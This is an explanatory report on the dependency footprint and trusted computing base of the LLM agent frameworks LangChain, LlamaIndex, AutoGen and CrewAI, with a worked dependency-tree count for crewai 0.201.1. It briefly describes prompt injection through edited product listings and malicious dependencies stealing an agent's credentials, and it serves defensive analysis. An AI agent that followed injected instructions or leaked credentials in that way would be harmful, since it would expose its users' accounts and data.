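# Code size and dependency footprint of LLM agent frameworks

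## What code must a defender trust when running an agent framework?

An LLM agent is a program in which a large language model chooses actions and ordinary code carries them out. The model only produces text, so other software has to send it the user's request, read the reply, carry out the chosen action, such as looking up a price or deleting a file, and report the result so that the model can choose again. Agent frameworks are libraries that provide this software. *An Empirical Study of Agent Developer Practices in AI Agent Frameworks* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports more than one hundred open-source frameworks on GitHub and examines ten of them closely.

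Four of those ten frameworks matter here. LangChain, one of the earliest, offers modular components for building agents. LlamaIndex specialises in retrieving documents from outside sources and giving them to the model to base its answers on. AutoGen treats a task as a conversation among several agents. CrewAI organises agents into a "crew" and assigns them roles and tasks. Wang and colleagues also found that most developers now combine several frameworks, so a single application may well contain more than one of the four.

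An agent typically holds a key to a model provider's service, and often keys to a mailbox, a database or a cloud account. The framework runs in the same environment as those keys, along with much code that its developers did not write. A defender needs to know how much code runs there and whether the amount helps predict the risk.

### Packages and dependencies

Python programmers usually install packages, which are units of code that other people have published in a registry. The main Python registry is PyPI, the Python Package Index. Most packages need other packages to work. The ones a package lists as requirements are its direct dependencies, and those required only by other dependencies are its transitive dependencies. The usual install command, `pip install` followed by a package's name, fetches the package and all of its direct and transitive dependencies.

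A package's total dependencies can far outnumber its direct ones. The package langchain-openai, which connects LangChain to OpenAI's models, has four direct dependencies. The *langchain-openai* page from FOSSA, a company that tracks open-source components, lists a total of 37 including transitive dependencies, based on what each package declares. One of the four is langchain-core, the base layer of LangChain. Version 1.4.0 of langchain-core, which LangChain (2026) released in May, has nine direct dependencies of its own. They include Pydantic, which checks that data has the expected shape; PyYAML, which reads a common format for configuration files; tenacity, which retries operations that fail; and langsmith, which connects to LangChain's platform for testing and monitoring applications. pepy.tech's *langchain-core* page lists about 158 million downloads in thirty days in late 2026, including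 downloads by automated builds.

Some dependencies are optional. An extra is a named set of optional dependencies that the user requests in square brackets at install time. For example, `pip install openai[aiohttp]` installs OpenAI's client library for its models with an alternative networking library. Frameworks also have integration packages, such as langchain-openai, each of which connects the framework to one outside model, database or service. The default install is what the user gets without choosing any options.

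### One tool call from start to finish

LangChain's *Agents* guide gives the example of a shop's agent that helps a customer find the most popular wireless headphones and check whether they are in stock. The agent has two tools (functions the model can request), one to search the product catalogue and one to check the inventory. Suppose the developer uses an OpenAI model and the inventory is in a password-protected database.

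The developer's program calls `create_agent`, a function in the langchain package that represents the agent as a graph of steps. A related package, langgraph, runs the graph. The framework first builds the prompt by combining the developer's standing instructions with the customer's message and attaching a description of each tool. Much of the code for this is in langchain-core, which contains LangChain's modules for prompts, language models and output parsers.

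The integration package langchain-openai then calls the model by passing the request to OpenAI's client, which had reached version 3.41.0 by late October (OpenAI, 2026). The client needs an API key, a secret string that identifies the paying account. LangChain tells users to put the key in an environment variable, a named setting that a program receives when it starts, and the client reads it from there by default. HTTPX2, a general-purpose library for web requests, then sends the request and the key over the network.

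The client converts the reply into Pydantic objects, and langchain-openai converts those into LangChain's own message type. If the model generated any tool calls, the message lists them, each with a function name, its arguments and an identifier. Here the first call is to the catalogue search, with "wireless headphones" as the argument.

A component of langgraph then picks the function. LangChain's *ToolNode* documentation describes a class that holds the available tools by name and runs the one the model named. Middleware, code that the developer inserts between the steps, can inspect or alter the call before it reaches the tool. The tool is an ordinary Python function that runs inside the same program as everything before it and can do whatever that program can do. When the model next requests the stock of a particular pair, the inventory function opens the database with the program's password.

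The framework wraps the tool's result in a message, adds it to the conversation and calls the model again. According to LangChain's *create_agent* page, this repeats until a reply contains no tool calls. By default, the framework sends the model a description of the mistake if its arguments were unusable, but passes errors from the tool itself to the developer's program.

Besides the shop's own code, at least seven packages (langchain, langgraph, langchain-core, langchain-openai, openai, HTTPX2 and Pydantic) handled the exchange before the customer learned that ten pairs were in stock. Many of the other installed packages had little or nothing to do with it. Whether a defender can disregard them depends on which of two security concepts applies.

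### Trusted computing base and attack surface

The trusted computing base (TCB) is all the code and hardware whose failure or compromise could break a system's security policy, the rules on who may do what. The *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria* (US Department of Defense, 1985), known as the Orange Book, gives the classic definition of the TCB as all the protection mechanisms, in hardware, firmware and software, that together enforce the policy. It also requires designers to build the TCB so that protection does not depend on trust in anything outside it. Any component, even one with no security job, therefore belongs to the TCB unless something prevents it from doing harm.

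The attack surface is the set of points at which an attacker can send data to a system, receive data from it or run code in it. The *attack surface* entry in the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) places these points on the system's boundary. In the shop, the customer's message is one such point. The catalogue is another, because anyone who can edit a product listing can hide instructions to the model in it, an attack called prompt injection.

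The trusted computing base (TCB) concerns what would happen if a component went wrong, while the attack surface concerns where an attacker can reach the system. The retry library tenacity does not need to process text from customers or suppliers, so a survey of the places where hostile text enters would omit it. But malicious code planted in tenacity could take the database password, so the library belongs to the TCB. Conversely, a converter for suppliers' PDF files is part of the attack surface because it may receive hostile input. If it runs in a sandbox with no passwords or network access, its failure does not expose the database password, so it is outside the TCB for that password.

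### No boundaries inside a Python process

The argument about tenacity depends on how Python runs code. A process is a running program with its own area of memory. Operating systems separate processes from one another, but they do not separate the libraries within a process. When a Python program imports a package, the interpreter runs that package's code in the process's memory and under its user account. The package can then read every environment variable, including the API key, open any file the account can open, and connect to any server the network allows. It can also replace functions in other packages while the program runs, as programmers routinely do in software tests. For instance, it could replace the function that sends requests with one that also sends a copy elsewhere.

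*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) defines a stricter arrangement called a "protected subsystem", a collection of procedures and data in its own domain, which other code can enter only at designated points. Python packages separate public from private code only by convention. They document functions for outside use, and OpenAI, for example, declares most names in its client that begin with an underscore to be private, but the interpreter does not enforce this.

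No boundary separates a logging or monitoring library from the code that holds the API keys. LangChain's base layer, for example, requires the monitoring library langsmith. Nothing suggests that langsmith misbehaves, but its position would allow it to. The Department of Defense's glossary calls this kind of threat a Trojan horse, which it defines as a useful program with hidden functions that exploit the legitimate authorizations of the process that invokes it. An attacker who gets such code into a dependency can use the agent's own permissions and does not have to break into anything else.

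An installed package that the program never imports does not ordinarily run, so a list of installed packages can overstate what is in the process. Developers can also isolate tools by running them in separate processes or containers with their own narrow credentials. Replacing the long-lived API key with short-lived tokens, which OpenAI's client supports, shortens the time for which a stolen credential works. But in one of the arrangements that OpenAI documents, the client proves its identity with a token from a file, and any other package in the process can read the same file.

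### Why engineers want the trusted part small

Saltzer and Schroeder put "economy of mechanism" first among their eight design principles: keep the design as simple and small as possible. The principle applies to any software, but they stressed it for protection mechanisms because normal use does not reveal errors that open unwanted paths to the data. Normal users do not try improper paths, so someone has to find these errors by reading the software line by line, which can succeed only if the design is small and simple.

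The Orange Book turned this into an evaluation criterion. It adopted three requirements from a 1972 study for the US Air Force on the mechanism that checks each program's access to data. The mechanism must be tamperproof, it must operate on every access, and it must be small enough that its analysis and testing can be shown to be complete. The Department of Defense therefore wanted a trusted computing base (TCB) "as simple as possible consistent with the functions it has to perform", and observed that confidence becomes harder to justify as the amount of code grows. According to the Orange Book, when developers add security to an existing system, the TCB spreads over much of that system, and the best remaining evidence is testing, which can never be exhaustive for anything so complex. The department confined such systems to its lower evaluation classes. An agent that keeps its framework,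 tools and credentials in one process looks much more like these systems than like the small kernels the department preferred.

The amount of code affects how well people can review it, but some lines carry more risk than others, and fewer lines don't always mean a simpler design. For example, certifi, one of langchain-openai's four direct dependencies, contains hardly any code and is mostly a list of the authorities that vouch for the identity of websites. A tampered copy could lead a program that relies on it to accept an impostor as genuine.

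### The burden on the framework when the model is untrusted

The model is the least predictable component of an agent. In *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) point out that in many agents it is also a central part of the trusted computing base (TCB), because nothing else stops a harmful action. They consider this a poor foundation. If a model correctly refuses unauthorised access 99% of the time, an attacker can exploit the other 1%, and nobody can prove that the model will always enforce a policy. A growing line of work therefore treats the model as untrusted and enforces limits in conventional code around it.

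*Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026), a design for a runtime that controls what agents may do, assumes that an adversary may control the model's output, the documents it retrieves and the results of its tools. It therefore excludes the model from the trusted computing base (TCB), which consists of the runtime's managers, the Python interpreter, the storage layer, the host operating system and several other components, including the human who approves requests. If the operator turns on the bundled graphical interface, that interface's dependency supply chain also joins the TCB, because it can reach the operator's controls.

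In a LangChain application, the corresponding safeguards are in the framework and in the code that developers attach to it. The framework determines which functions a tool call can reach, and developers can make it wait for a person to confirm an action. The LangChain guide also shows middleware that withholds a data-deletion tool from anyone who is not an administrator. That example edits the list of tools that the model sees, and Zhang warns against treating an action's visibility as permission to perform it. Checking the call itself would be a stronger safeguard. Either way, Python code in the agent's process enforces the policy, and every package in that process could undermine it.

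Comparisons of frameworks by lines of code or number of dependencies rely on two claims that are easy to confuse. The first is that more code and more packages mean a larger trusted computing base (TCB), the code a defender has to trust. The second is that a bigger framework leaves an application more exposed by giving attackers more ways in. The claim about trust already has some support because the code runs in a shared process. Supporting the claim about exposure requires evidence from the vulnerabilities that researchers have found and the routes that attackers have taken.

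## How are lines of code and dependencies counted?

Two correct measurements of the same agent framework can differ by a large factor. The tools may treat comments differently and, more importantly, the people measuring may disagree about what counts as part of the framework. The claims about trust and exposure both depend on these figures, so the counting rules come first.

### Physical lines and source lines

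A physical line is everything between two line breaks in a file. Source lines of code (SLOC) are the physical lines that contain program text, excluding blank lines and comments. cloc, a command-line counter for many programming languages, reports blank, comment and source lines separately. It identifies each file's language, usually from its file extension, removes comments with filters for that language, and counts the remaining lines.

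A Python file of twelve physical lines might contain two blank lines, one comment, a three-line docstring (text inside a function that describes what it does) and six lines of statements. According to Debian's *cloc(1)* manual page, cloc treats docstrings as comments by default, so it would report six source lines. With the option `--docstring-as-code`, it would report nine. Spreading a function call over five lines instead of one would also raise the count by four without changing what the program does.

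Another tool, scc, has different defaults from cloc. Both tools skip binary files and the folders where version-control systems keep their history. scc also skips files that the project's ignore lists exclude and several kinds of lock file, which are machine-written lists of exact dependency versions. cloc counts files with identical contents once, while scc counts every copy by default. scc also counts code that another program generated, unless the user opts out.

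The "code" total in these reports can include data and documentation as well as program source. scc's documentation shows a run on Redis, a database written mainly in C. The project has 464,459 physical lines, and subtracting 53,796 blank lines and 64,743 comment lines leaves 345,920 lines of "code". C files and their headers make up 222,133 of those lines, or about 64%, but the total also includes 25,388 lines of JSON (a data format), 6,718 lines of HTML and 3,421 lines of Markdown text.

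### Repository, published package or imported modules

A line counter measures whatever folder it is given, and for a framework there are three reasonable choices.

The source repository is the easiest place to count lines, because it is public and takes one command to download. It also contains tests, examples and documentation that may never reach a user. The workspace of *ARES* (2026), a physics simulation program written in Rust, has about 254,000 lines, or roughly 206,000 without the tests. A repository can also hold several packages that its developers publish separately, in which case its line count includes code that a given user did not install.

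The published package is closer to what a defender has to trust, because it is what `pip install` puts on the machine. Most Python packages arrive as a wheel, a zip archive that the installer unpacks into a folder. A count of the unpacked files excludes anything the developers left out of the package and includes any tests they shipped. Covering the whole installation means repeating the count for every dependency.

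The narrowest count covers only the modules that the program imports. A module is usually a single Python file, and the interpreter keeps a list of those it has loaded, so one can run the agent on some work and then count the lines in the listed files. The result depends on the work. If the agent loads its PDF reader only when a PDF arrives, a test run without PDFs will miss that code. This count suits one particular application better than a comparison of frameworks, and it can't establish what code some other run could reach, which requires reachability analysis.

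### Compiled code that a Python count misses

Much of the code in a Python installation is not Python, and line counters skip any of it that is shipped as binary files. Packages that must run fast, or that make an existing library available in Python, often contain parts written in C, C++ or Rust. Developers compile these parts beforehand because installing a wheel involves no compilation. For a package such as onnxruntime, which runs machine-learning models, a line count includes the Python layer that users call but none of the C++ underneath.

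Counting every language in a package's repository covers only some of the compiled code that the package ships. *Cross-Ecosystem Vulnerability Analysis for Python Applications* (2026) distinguishes native extensions, which developers write together with the Python code, from other binaries, which include libraries taken from outside projects. The repository normally contains the source of the native extensions but not of the outside libraries, which is kept in those projects' own repositories. On Linux, a tool called auditwheel adds many of these libraries. Python's packaging rules limit which system libraries a wheel may rely on the user's machine to provide, and auditwheel copies the others into the wheel.

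In *Unmasking Phantom Dependencies with Software Bill-of-Materials as Ecosystem-Neutral Metadata*, Larson (2025) estimated how common this is by searching the 5,000 most downloaded packages on PyPI for the folder that auditwheel leaves behind. Larson found it in 212 packages, which is a lower bound because other tools bundle libraries too. Thirty-five of the packages included libssl, part of the OpenSSL encryption library. Larson also found signs of C or C++ in 567 of the 5,000 packages and of Rust in 95.

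Dependency counts also miss these libraries. The image library Pillow bundles 16 of them, as Larson reports in *PEP 770* (2025), and the common scanners Syft and Grype detect none because Python's package metadata cannot describe them. One of the 16, libwebp, had a flaw in 2023 that attackers were already exploiting and could reach through Pillow's functions. The list of Python packages alone would not have shown a user that the flaw affected Pillow.

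*PEP 770*, which Python's maintainers accepted in April 2025, is a standard that lets a package include a machine-readable list of the software inside it. Later that year, Larson reported in *PEP 770 was accepted in April, what's happened since?* that auditwheel had adopted the standard and that more than 300 projects on PyPI were shipping such lists. The lists help with counting components but do not give their lines of code. Even with the right source, it can be hard to show that a given binary was built from it. *Reproducibility is Not Enough* (2026) found that wheels with compiled parts pass a check against their source far less often than pure Python wheels, because compilers and their settings introduce differences. A line count for compiled code therefore describes the published source, and the user often has to assume that the binary matches it.

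### From declared requirements to a list of packages

A dependency count begins with the requirements that a package declares. Each requirement names another package and usually gives a range of acceptable versions. The installer then looks for a set of versions that satisfies every requirement, a step called resolution. Astral's *Resolution*, a guide to its installer uv, gives the example of a project that depends on two packages, foo and bar. Both require a third package, lib, but foo requires version 1.0.0 or later and bar requires 2.0.0 or later. The installer selects lib 2.0.0, which satisfies both, and installs it once. It does the same for the requirements of every package it adds, until there are no new packages to add. The dependency count is the number of distinct package names in the final set.

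When a requirement allows a range of versions, the package count can change over time. Astral's guide shows two ways to resolve `flask>=2.0.0`, which asks for version 2.0.0 or later of the web framework Flask. Using the newest available versions gives seven packages, including Flask itself. Using the oldest allowed versions gives six, because Flask 2.0.0 did not yet require a package called blinker. uv prefers the newest versions by default, so the same requirement can produce a longer or shorter list next month. It also keeps versions that are specified in an existing lock file or already on the machine, so two colleagues may get different results on the same day. To repeat an old count, one can tell uv to ignore files uploaded after a chosen date.

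A package can also require another only on certain Python versions or operating systems, such as Python 3.8 and earlier or Windows. uv can create one lock file that covers all platforms, and such a file may list the same package several times. In one of Astral's examples, the file lists three versions of NumPy, each for a different range of Python versions, although any single installation would contain only one. Counting the entries in such a file overstates how many packages are installed.

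Extras also add packages, and either the user or a dependency can request them. If a dependency lists another package's extra in its own requirements, that extra becomes part of the default install.

### The dependency tree of crewai 0.201.1

The CrewAI user forum thread *Installation failure of crewai-tools on Python 3.13.7* contains a full example of a dependency tree. In autumn 2025, someone could not install crewai-tools, a companion package, and another user replied with the tree from a working installation. It lists every direct and indirect dependency of version 0.201.1 of crewai, the framework's main package.

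The command `uv tree` prints each package on its own line, with its dependencies indented beneath it. If a package has already appeared with its dependencies, uv prints only the name again and adds an asterisk. The part of the tree beneath crewai has 244 lines, far more than the number of dependencies, because popular packages recur. For example, typing-extensions, a small helper library, takes up 13 of the lines. uv also has an option to print the repeated branches in full, which would lengthen the tree without adding any packages.

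Counting each name once gives 144 packages. The 26 listed one level below crewai are its direct dependencies, and the other 118 are transitive. One of the 26 is uv, the program that printed the tree.

Three of the 144 dependencies probably do not belong in the count: pysocks, email-validator and dnspython. The tree lists pysocks as an extra of the networking library urllib3 and email-validator as an extra of Pydantic, and email-validator requires dnspython. Where chromadb requires an extra of the web server uvicorn, the tree shows `uvicorn[standard]`, but the lines for urllib3 and Pydantic have no such label. Most likely, something else in that user's environment required those two extras. Without the three packages, crewai has 141 dependencies. The four packages that only uvicorn's extra brings in stay in the count, because chromadb requires that extra on every installation.

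Chromadb is by far the largest branch. It is a database that finds stored texts by similarity of meaning, and it depends directly or indirectly on 87 distinct packages. These include a client for Kubernetes, a system for running software across clusters of machines. The client requires google-auth, which handles Google credentials, and libraries for the OAuth login protocol. The client and the packages that only it needs total ten. Chromadb also requires onnxruntime, which brings in five packages of its own, including sympy, a library for symbolic algebra.

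Removing chromadb from crewai would eliminate 38 packages, including chromadb itself, rather than 87, because 50 of the 87 also serve other parts of the framework. For instance, the OpenAI client needs httpx, and several packages need requests. The figure of 38 is more useful to a developer who wants to shorten the list.

Pyvis draws interactive diagrams of networks. It requires IPython, an interactive shell for running Python commands. IPython in turn requires a code-completion engine, a library for building terminal interfaces and another for controlling terminal programs. Pyvis and the packages installed only because of it accounted for 18 of the packages in the default install. An agent that answers customers on a server has little use for any of them.

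Chromadb and pyvis account for 56 of the 141 packages, or about 40%. The total for crewai 0.201.1 therefore depends at least as much on a couple of its developers' choices about what to include by default as on what is needed to run an agent. The total also applies only to that release, and CrewAI's requirements have changed since.

### Where the count stops

The choice of what to include in a dependency count can matter more than anything the counting tool does. The crewai tree, for example, covers only Python packages and leaves out the Python interpreter, the operating system and the libraries bundled inside wheels, all of which could expose the agent's credentials just as easily.

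In *MicroHasTEE*, Krook (2026) is unusually open about how the code was counted. MicroHasTEE is a framework for writing microcontroller software in Haskell, and it uses hardware to isolate sensitive code from the rest. Krook puts its trusted computing base (TCB) at 36,587 SLOC. The largest item is the standard library, at 13,258 lines. Krook deliberately counts every line of each library module the build loads, even if only one or two definitions are needed and the Haskell compiler later discards the unused ones. The compiler itself adds another 10,137 lines.

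In the other direction, Krook states that the TCB also depends on the C compiler, the C library, the linker and the assembler, but leaves them out to keep the presentation simple. Yet code from the C library and the compiler's support library takes up 72.3 of the 232.7 kibibytes (31%) in the finished program for the protected side of the chip. It would have been just as easy to defend counting only the 4,548 lines written for MicroHasTEE, or only the framework's core of about 400 lines. The same software could therefore be reported as about 400 lines or as 36,587, which would give readers very different impressions of its size.

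Dependency counts have the same weakness. Mainardi (2023), in *The Rising Threat of Software Supply Chain Attacks*, an article for Linux Foundation Europe, packaged several small projects as containers. A container bundles an application with the parts of an operating system it needs, and developers usually build it on a ready-made base image. A scan of a Python project with the machine-learning library PyTorch found 35 Python packages and 429 packages from the Debian Linux base image. A JavaScript project built on Alpine, a much smaller Linux system, got only 17 packages from its base image. Someone choosing between agent frameworks to save a few dozen packages could add or remove several times as many by changing the base image.

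That comparison needs some care because packages vary in size. Mainardi recalls left-pad, an eleven-line JavaScript package whose removal from its registry broke many other projects. In a dependency count, left-pad counts the same as onnxruntime. Many of the 429 Debian packages are separate programs outside the agent's process, and the agent may never start them. They give a defender reason to examine the container as well as the framework, but adding 429 to 35 would mix two rather different kinds of trust.

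### What a reported count has to state

Counts are comparable only if a reader could repeat them. For dependencies, the report has to give the framework's exact version, the date of the resolution, the operating system, the Python version, and any extras, or state that there were none. The date is needed because the framework's version fixes its own code but usually leaves its dependencies free to change.

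It matters which tool produced a count, because tools define the same terms differently. Crewai 0.201.1 has 26 direct dependencies in the sense used so far, but the summary in pipdeptree's *CLI reference* uses "direct" for packages that nothing else in the environment requires. If a user installed only crewai, pipdeptree would count crewai as direct and all 26 of its requirements as transitive.

Finally, the report has to state whether the total includes the framework itself, bundled libraries or the base image. For lines of code, it also has to state whether the count covers the repository, the published package or the imported modules, which languages it includes, and how it treats tests and docstrings.

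By this standard, the forum thread is good but incomplete evidence. It includes the crewai and Python versions, the command and the full output, so anyone can recount the tree. It omits the operating system, which was probably Linux or macOS because the tree includes uvloop, which does not support Windows. The user's project also contained other packages, which uv resolved together with crewai, so a clean installation of crewai alone might have produced a slightly different set.

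FOSSA's count of 37 dependencies for langchain-openai is hard to compare with the 141 for crewai, because it comes from declared requirements and not from an installation for a stated platform and date. The langchain-openai package is also only a connector, whereas crewai is a whole framework that installs a database client by default. The two counts therefore don't show that LangChain is about a quarter of CrewAI's size.

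## How large are LangChain, LlamaIndex, AutoGen and CrewAI?

CrewAI installs more by default than LangChain. In April 2026, the main crewai package had 30 direct dependencies, while the main langchain package had three. These counts exaggerate the difference because LangChain splits its code among several packages, which have their own dependencies. LlamaIndex and AutoGen are also split into several packages, and users choose which to install, so a figure for either framework means little without the exact install command.

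### What LangChain's three requirements bring in

Version 1.2.15 of the langchain package, released on 3 April (LangChain, 2026), requires langchain-core, langgraph and Pydantic. Arch Linux's July build, *python-langchain 1.3.14-1* (2026), requires the same three packages.

LangChain has only three direct dependencies partly because, with version 1.0 in October 2025, it reduced the package to what it considered the essential parts and moved older functions into a separate package, langchain-classic. LangChain lists at least eight direct dependencies for version 1.0.7 of langchain-classic, including the networking library requests and a package that splits long texts into pieces. Developers whose programs still use the old functions have to install langchain-classic as well, so they need more than three dependencies.

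The nine direct dependencies of langchain-core 1.4.0 are Pydantic, PyYAML, tenacity, langsmith and five small packages. Of the small packages, jsonpatch applies changes to structured data, packaging compares version numbers, typing-extensions adds newer type annotations to older versions of Python, uuid-utils generates unique identifiers, and langchain-protocol defines the format for streaming an agent's output to other programs.

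Langsmith, the client for LangChain's monitoring platform, is the most interesting of the nine for a defender. Langchain-core requires it, so every LangChain installation includes it, even if the developer has no account on the platform. The client does not send records of an agent's runs until someone configures it to.

Langgraph has six dependencies of its own in a 1.x release, according to a copy of its installation guide hosted by Mintlify, a documentation service. Two of them, langchain-core and Pydantic, are already on LangChain's list. The other four are langgraph-checkpoint, which defines how an agent's state is saved; langgraph-prebuilt, which contains ready-made agent components; langgraph-sdk, a client for LangGraph's server; and xxhash, which computes short fingerprints of data. An agent that runs entirely on one machine may not need the server client.

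Together these lists contain 15 different packages: the three direct dependencies, eight more from langchain-core and four more from langgraph. The full total is higher because several of the 15 have further requirements, such as the separate compiled package that Pydantic needs. The lists also come from different months, so 15 is a minimum for the 1.x series and not an exact count for any one release.

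None of the 15 packages connects to a model provider, so the user adds an integration package such as langchain-openai, which the shop's agent uses. LangChain publishes many of these. The company's PyPI account page, *LangChain*, lists 120 projects, although some are abandoned experiments or reserved names, and a typical application needs only a few.

### Three, 19 or 25 dependencies

Published dependency lists for the langchain package differ greatly in length even though the default requirements are the same. IBM's *langchain-1.2.10+ppc64le1 metadata and description* reproduces the full metadata for a version that LangChain released in February 2026. Of the 19 requirements in the metadata, three apply to everyone and 16 apply only if the user asks for a particular extra, such as `openai` or `anthropic`. A tool that ignores those conditions would report 19 direct dependencies.

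Arch Linux's page for LangChain lists 25 dependencies. Four are needed to run LangChain (Python itself and three Python packages), five to build the package, and 16 to test it. Only the three unconditional Python requirements belong in a comparison of default installs.

LangChain has continued to use extras for new features. Version 1.4.0, dated 1 September in LangChain's *Changelog* (2026), added support for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect models to outside tools. Users install it with `pip install "langchain[mcp]"`. The feature relies on FastMCP, a separate library that the default install does not include.

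LangChain's own MCP code now ships in the main package, replacing the separate langchain-mcp-adapters package. This adds code to every LangChain install without adding default dependencies, so a comparison based only on dependencies would not show it.

### How quickly a LangChain count goes out of date

LangChain's list of direct dependencies has been stable, but the versions it installs have changed. Langchain 1.2.15 accepts any version of langchain-core, its base layer, from 1.2.10 up to, but not including, 2.0.0. By 11 May 2026, LangChain had published 27 stable versions in that range. Two people who installed the same version of langchain five weeks apart could easily have received different versions of langchain-core.

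LangChain kept up this pace later in the year. pepy.tech's *langchain* (2026) dates version 1.5.0 to 11 November. Releasebot's *LangChain Updates & Release Notes* (2026) lists 14 releases of LangChain packages on 18 and 19 November, including langchain 1.5.2. The notes for 19 November also mention a change raising the minimum langgraph version to 1.2.16. In February, langchain 1.2.10 accepted only langgraph versions below 1.1.0.

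Many LangChain users are not running the newest release. In the quarter before pepy.tech's count, the most downloaded version was 0.3.27, from July 2025, with 12.9 million downloads, followed by 1.3.14 with 11.5 million and 0.1.11, from March 2024, with 9.9 million. No version had more than 2.5% of the total, and the figures include automated builds, which may download the same old version thousands of times. Still, they show that the short requirement list of the 1.x series does not apply to many installations, so a defender would need to count the packages on a particular machine to know what is there.

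### LlamaIndex's core and starter bundle

Either of two packages could reasonably count as LlamaIndex's default install. The first, llama-index-core, contains the framework's base code for loading documents, indexing them and retrieving the relevant parts. The second, llama-index, is a starter bundle that combines this base with a selection of integration packages, including those for OpenAI's models.

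The command `pip install llama-index` installs the bundle, so the bundle is the right choice for comparing default installs. `llama-index-core` is the better choice for a developer who plans to use another model provider and select each integration individually. A comparison can make LlamaIndex look small by reporting only the core, or large by reporting the bundle.

The choice also affects comparisons with LangChain, whose plain install doesn't include a client for any model provider. Comparing the LlamaIndex bundle with langchain alone would therefore count OpenAI's client only for LlamaIndex. It would be fairer to compare the bundle with langchain and langchain-openai together. Even then, the bundle would include tools for reading files, which LangChain leaves to other packages.

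### AutoGen and Microsoft Agent Framework

Microsoft rewrote AutoGen for version 0.4, released in January 2025, and split it into three main packages. The autogen-core package passes messages between agents and manages their execution. The autogen-agentchat package builds on it with ready-made agents and patterns for group conversations. The autogen-ext package connects to model providers and other outside services, and most of these connections require optional dependencies.

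Installing only `autogen-agentchat` gives a developer a working framework but no model to use with it. Developers usually then install `autogen-ext[openai]` or another extra for their chosen provider, so the size of an AutoGen installation depends heavily on which extras they pick. Line counts from before version 0.4 are of little help because they describe a different design.

AutoGen is now in maintenance mode. Microsoft still fixes problems but directs new projects to a successor, Microsoft Agent Framework, which also replaces Microsoft's older Semantic Kernel library. AutoGen's own code is therefore fairly stable, but its transitive dependencies can still change.

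The successor's main package, agent-framework, by contrast, requires the base package, agent-framework-core, with all of its extras. Running `pip install agent-framework` therefore installs every optional component of the core. A count of direct dependencies would be particularly misleading here, because a single requirement covers all of them. Developers who want fewer components can install agent-framework-core and choose the extras themselves.

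LangChain's main package lists its integrations as extras and installs none of them by default, while Agent Framework's main package installs all of its integrations. A tool that ignores extras would therefore count LangChain's dependencies nearly correctly but seriously undercount Agent Framework's.

### CrewAI grew after it dropped LangChain

CrewAI began as a layer on top of LangChain. Ecosyste.ms' *joaomdmoura / crewAI*, an index entry for the project's repository, lists the exact package versions used by a very early release, including langchain 0.0.331, which LangChain published on 6 November 2023. The entry lists 43 packages, although its summary gives 47. At least five of the 43, including pytest, are only for testing CrewAI, so at most 38 are for running it.

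By 2024 the required packages had become more varied. CrewAI 0.30.11 required 12 packages, listed in its packaging file, *pyproject.toml*. They included LangChain; embedchain, a library for answering questions from a user's documents; and three packages from OpenTelemetry, a project that provides standard tools for collecting data about running programs.

A later requirements file, from shortly before CrewAI 1.0, no longer lists LangChain or embedchain. The other ten packages remained, and Moura had added 16, for a total of 26. The additions include the chromadb database, the diagram library pyvis, and packages for reading PDF files and spreadsheets. CrewAI 0.201.1, from autumn 2025, also had 26 direct dependencies, and 141 dependencies in total.

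CrewAI's default install therefore grew to almost four times its early size even though the developers removed LangChain, another agent framework, from it. They had to write many of LangChain's functions themselves or get them elsewhere, but most of the growth seems to come from new features. For example, pyvis and the spreadsheet reader have no obvious connection to anything LangChain did for the early version.

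### When LiteLLM became optional

LiteLLM is a library that gives programs a single interface to many model providers. In the file from shortly before version 1.0, CrewAI required LiteLLM on every installation and allowed only version 1.74.9.

The next available file requires version 1.0.0 of the companion package crewai-tools, which places it at or very near CrewAI 1.0.0, in late 2025. It lists 25 direct dependencies, one fewer than before. Moura made LiteLLM an optional extra, removed a small messaging library, blinker, and added a package for MCP. CrewAI thus included MCP support in the default install, whereas LangChain later made it optional.

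The number of extras rose from 12 to 17 at the same time. The new extras install LiteLLM and client libraries for Anthropic, Google, Microsoft's Azure and Amazon's Bedrock. CrewAI had apparently begun to connect to these providers directly, so a developer who used only one of them no longer needed a general-purpose library.

The move also replaced CrewAI's pinned LiteLLM version with a requirement for version 1.74.9 or any later one. A file from early 2026 added a limit below version 3. Users who requested the extra could receive a much newer LiteLLM than the one previously pinned. Without the extra, LiteLLM would be installed only if another package required it.

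### CrewAI's requirements in 2026

The early 2026 file belongs to a version around 1.10.1. It dates from mid-January or later, because it requires a text-processing package whose version number, 2026.1.15, is a date. Moura lists 28 direct dependencies, adding httpx, textual, aiosqlite and lancedb and dropping pyvis.

These changes show that the number of direct dependencies is a poor measure of how much code is installed. Removing pyvis lowered the count by one, but pyvis had accounted for 18 packages in version 0.201.1. Adding httpx raised the count by one but probably installed nothing new, because OpenAI's client already needed it. Lancedb was added to the default install alongside chromadb, a database of the same kind.

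CrewAI's direct dependency count reached 30 in April 2026. DepScope's *crewai* (2026), an entry in a third-party package index, lists 53 dependencies for version 1.14.3, but this figure mixes required packages with extras. The first 30 names are in alphabetical order and include all 28 packages from the earlier file, plus aiofiles and PyYAML. A second series follows, which includes LiteLLM and the client libraries of model providers, repeats one of the first 30 and names another package twice. The first 30 are therefore probably the default requirements, and the other 23 entries are probably extras.

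In May, CrewAI's developers moved shared functions, such as telemetry and file-path handling, into a package called crewai-core. According to LaLonde's *crewai-core* (2026), users do not normally install this package themselves, because the main crewai package brings it in. Version 1.14.5 of crewai-core has 12 direct dependencies, nine of which were among the 30 that crewai listed in April. The later version 1.15.14 also has 12, according to DepScope's *crewai-core*.

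Splitting a package this way can lower its direct dependency count without reducing what gets installed. If crewai listed crewai-core instead of those nine packages, its count would fall from 30 to 22, but all nine would still be installed as transitive dependencies. Splitting code this way also explains part of the difference between LangChain's three direct dependencies and CrewAI's 30.

The May reorganisation may also have produced a real reduction. The developers moved CrewAI's command-line program into its own package, which can be used without the full framework, according to *crewai-cli* (Moura, 2026). The package has 16 direct dependencies, including textual, which draws interfaces in a terminal, and the installer uv. Developers who want both the framework and the command-line program can request the `cli` extra. A server that runs a finished agent has little need for textual or uv,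 so leaving them out of the default install would reduce the code a defender has to trust there.

### "Does not rely on external dependencies"

*Fast and Flexible Multi-Agent Automation Framework*, CrewAI's PyPI page for version 1.15.37, says that "CrewAI does not rely on external dependencies", unlike "frameworks like LangChain", and that this makes CrewAI leaner, faster and simpler.

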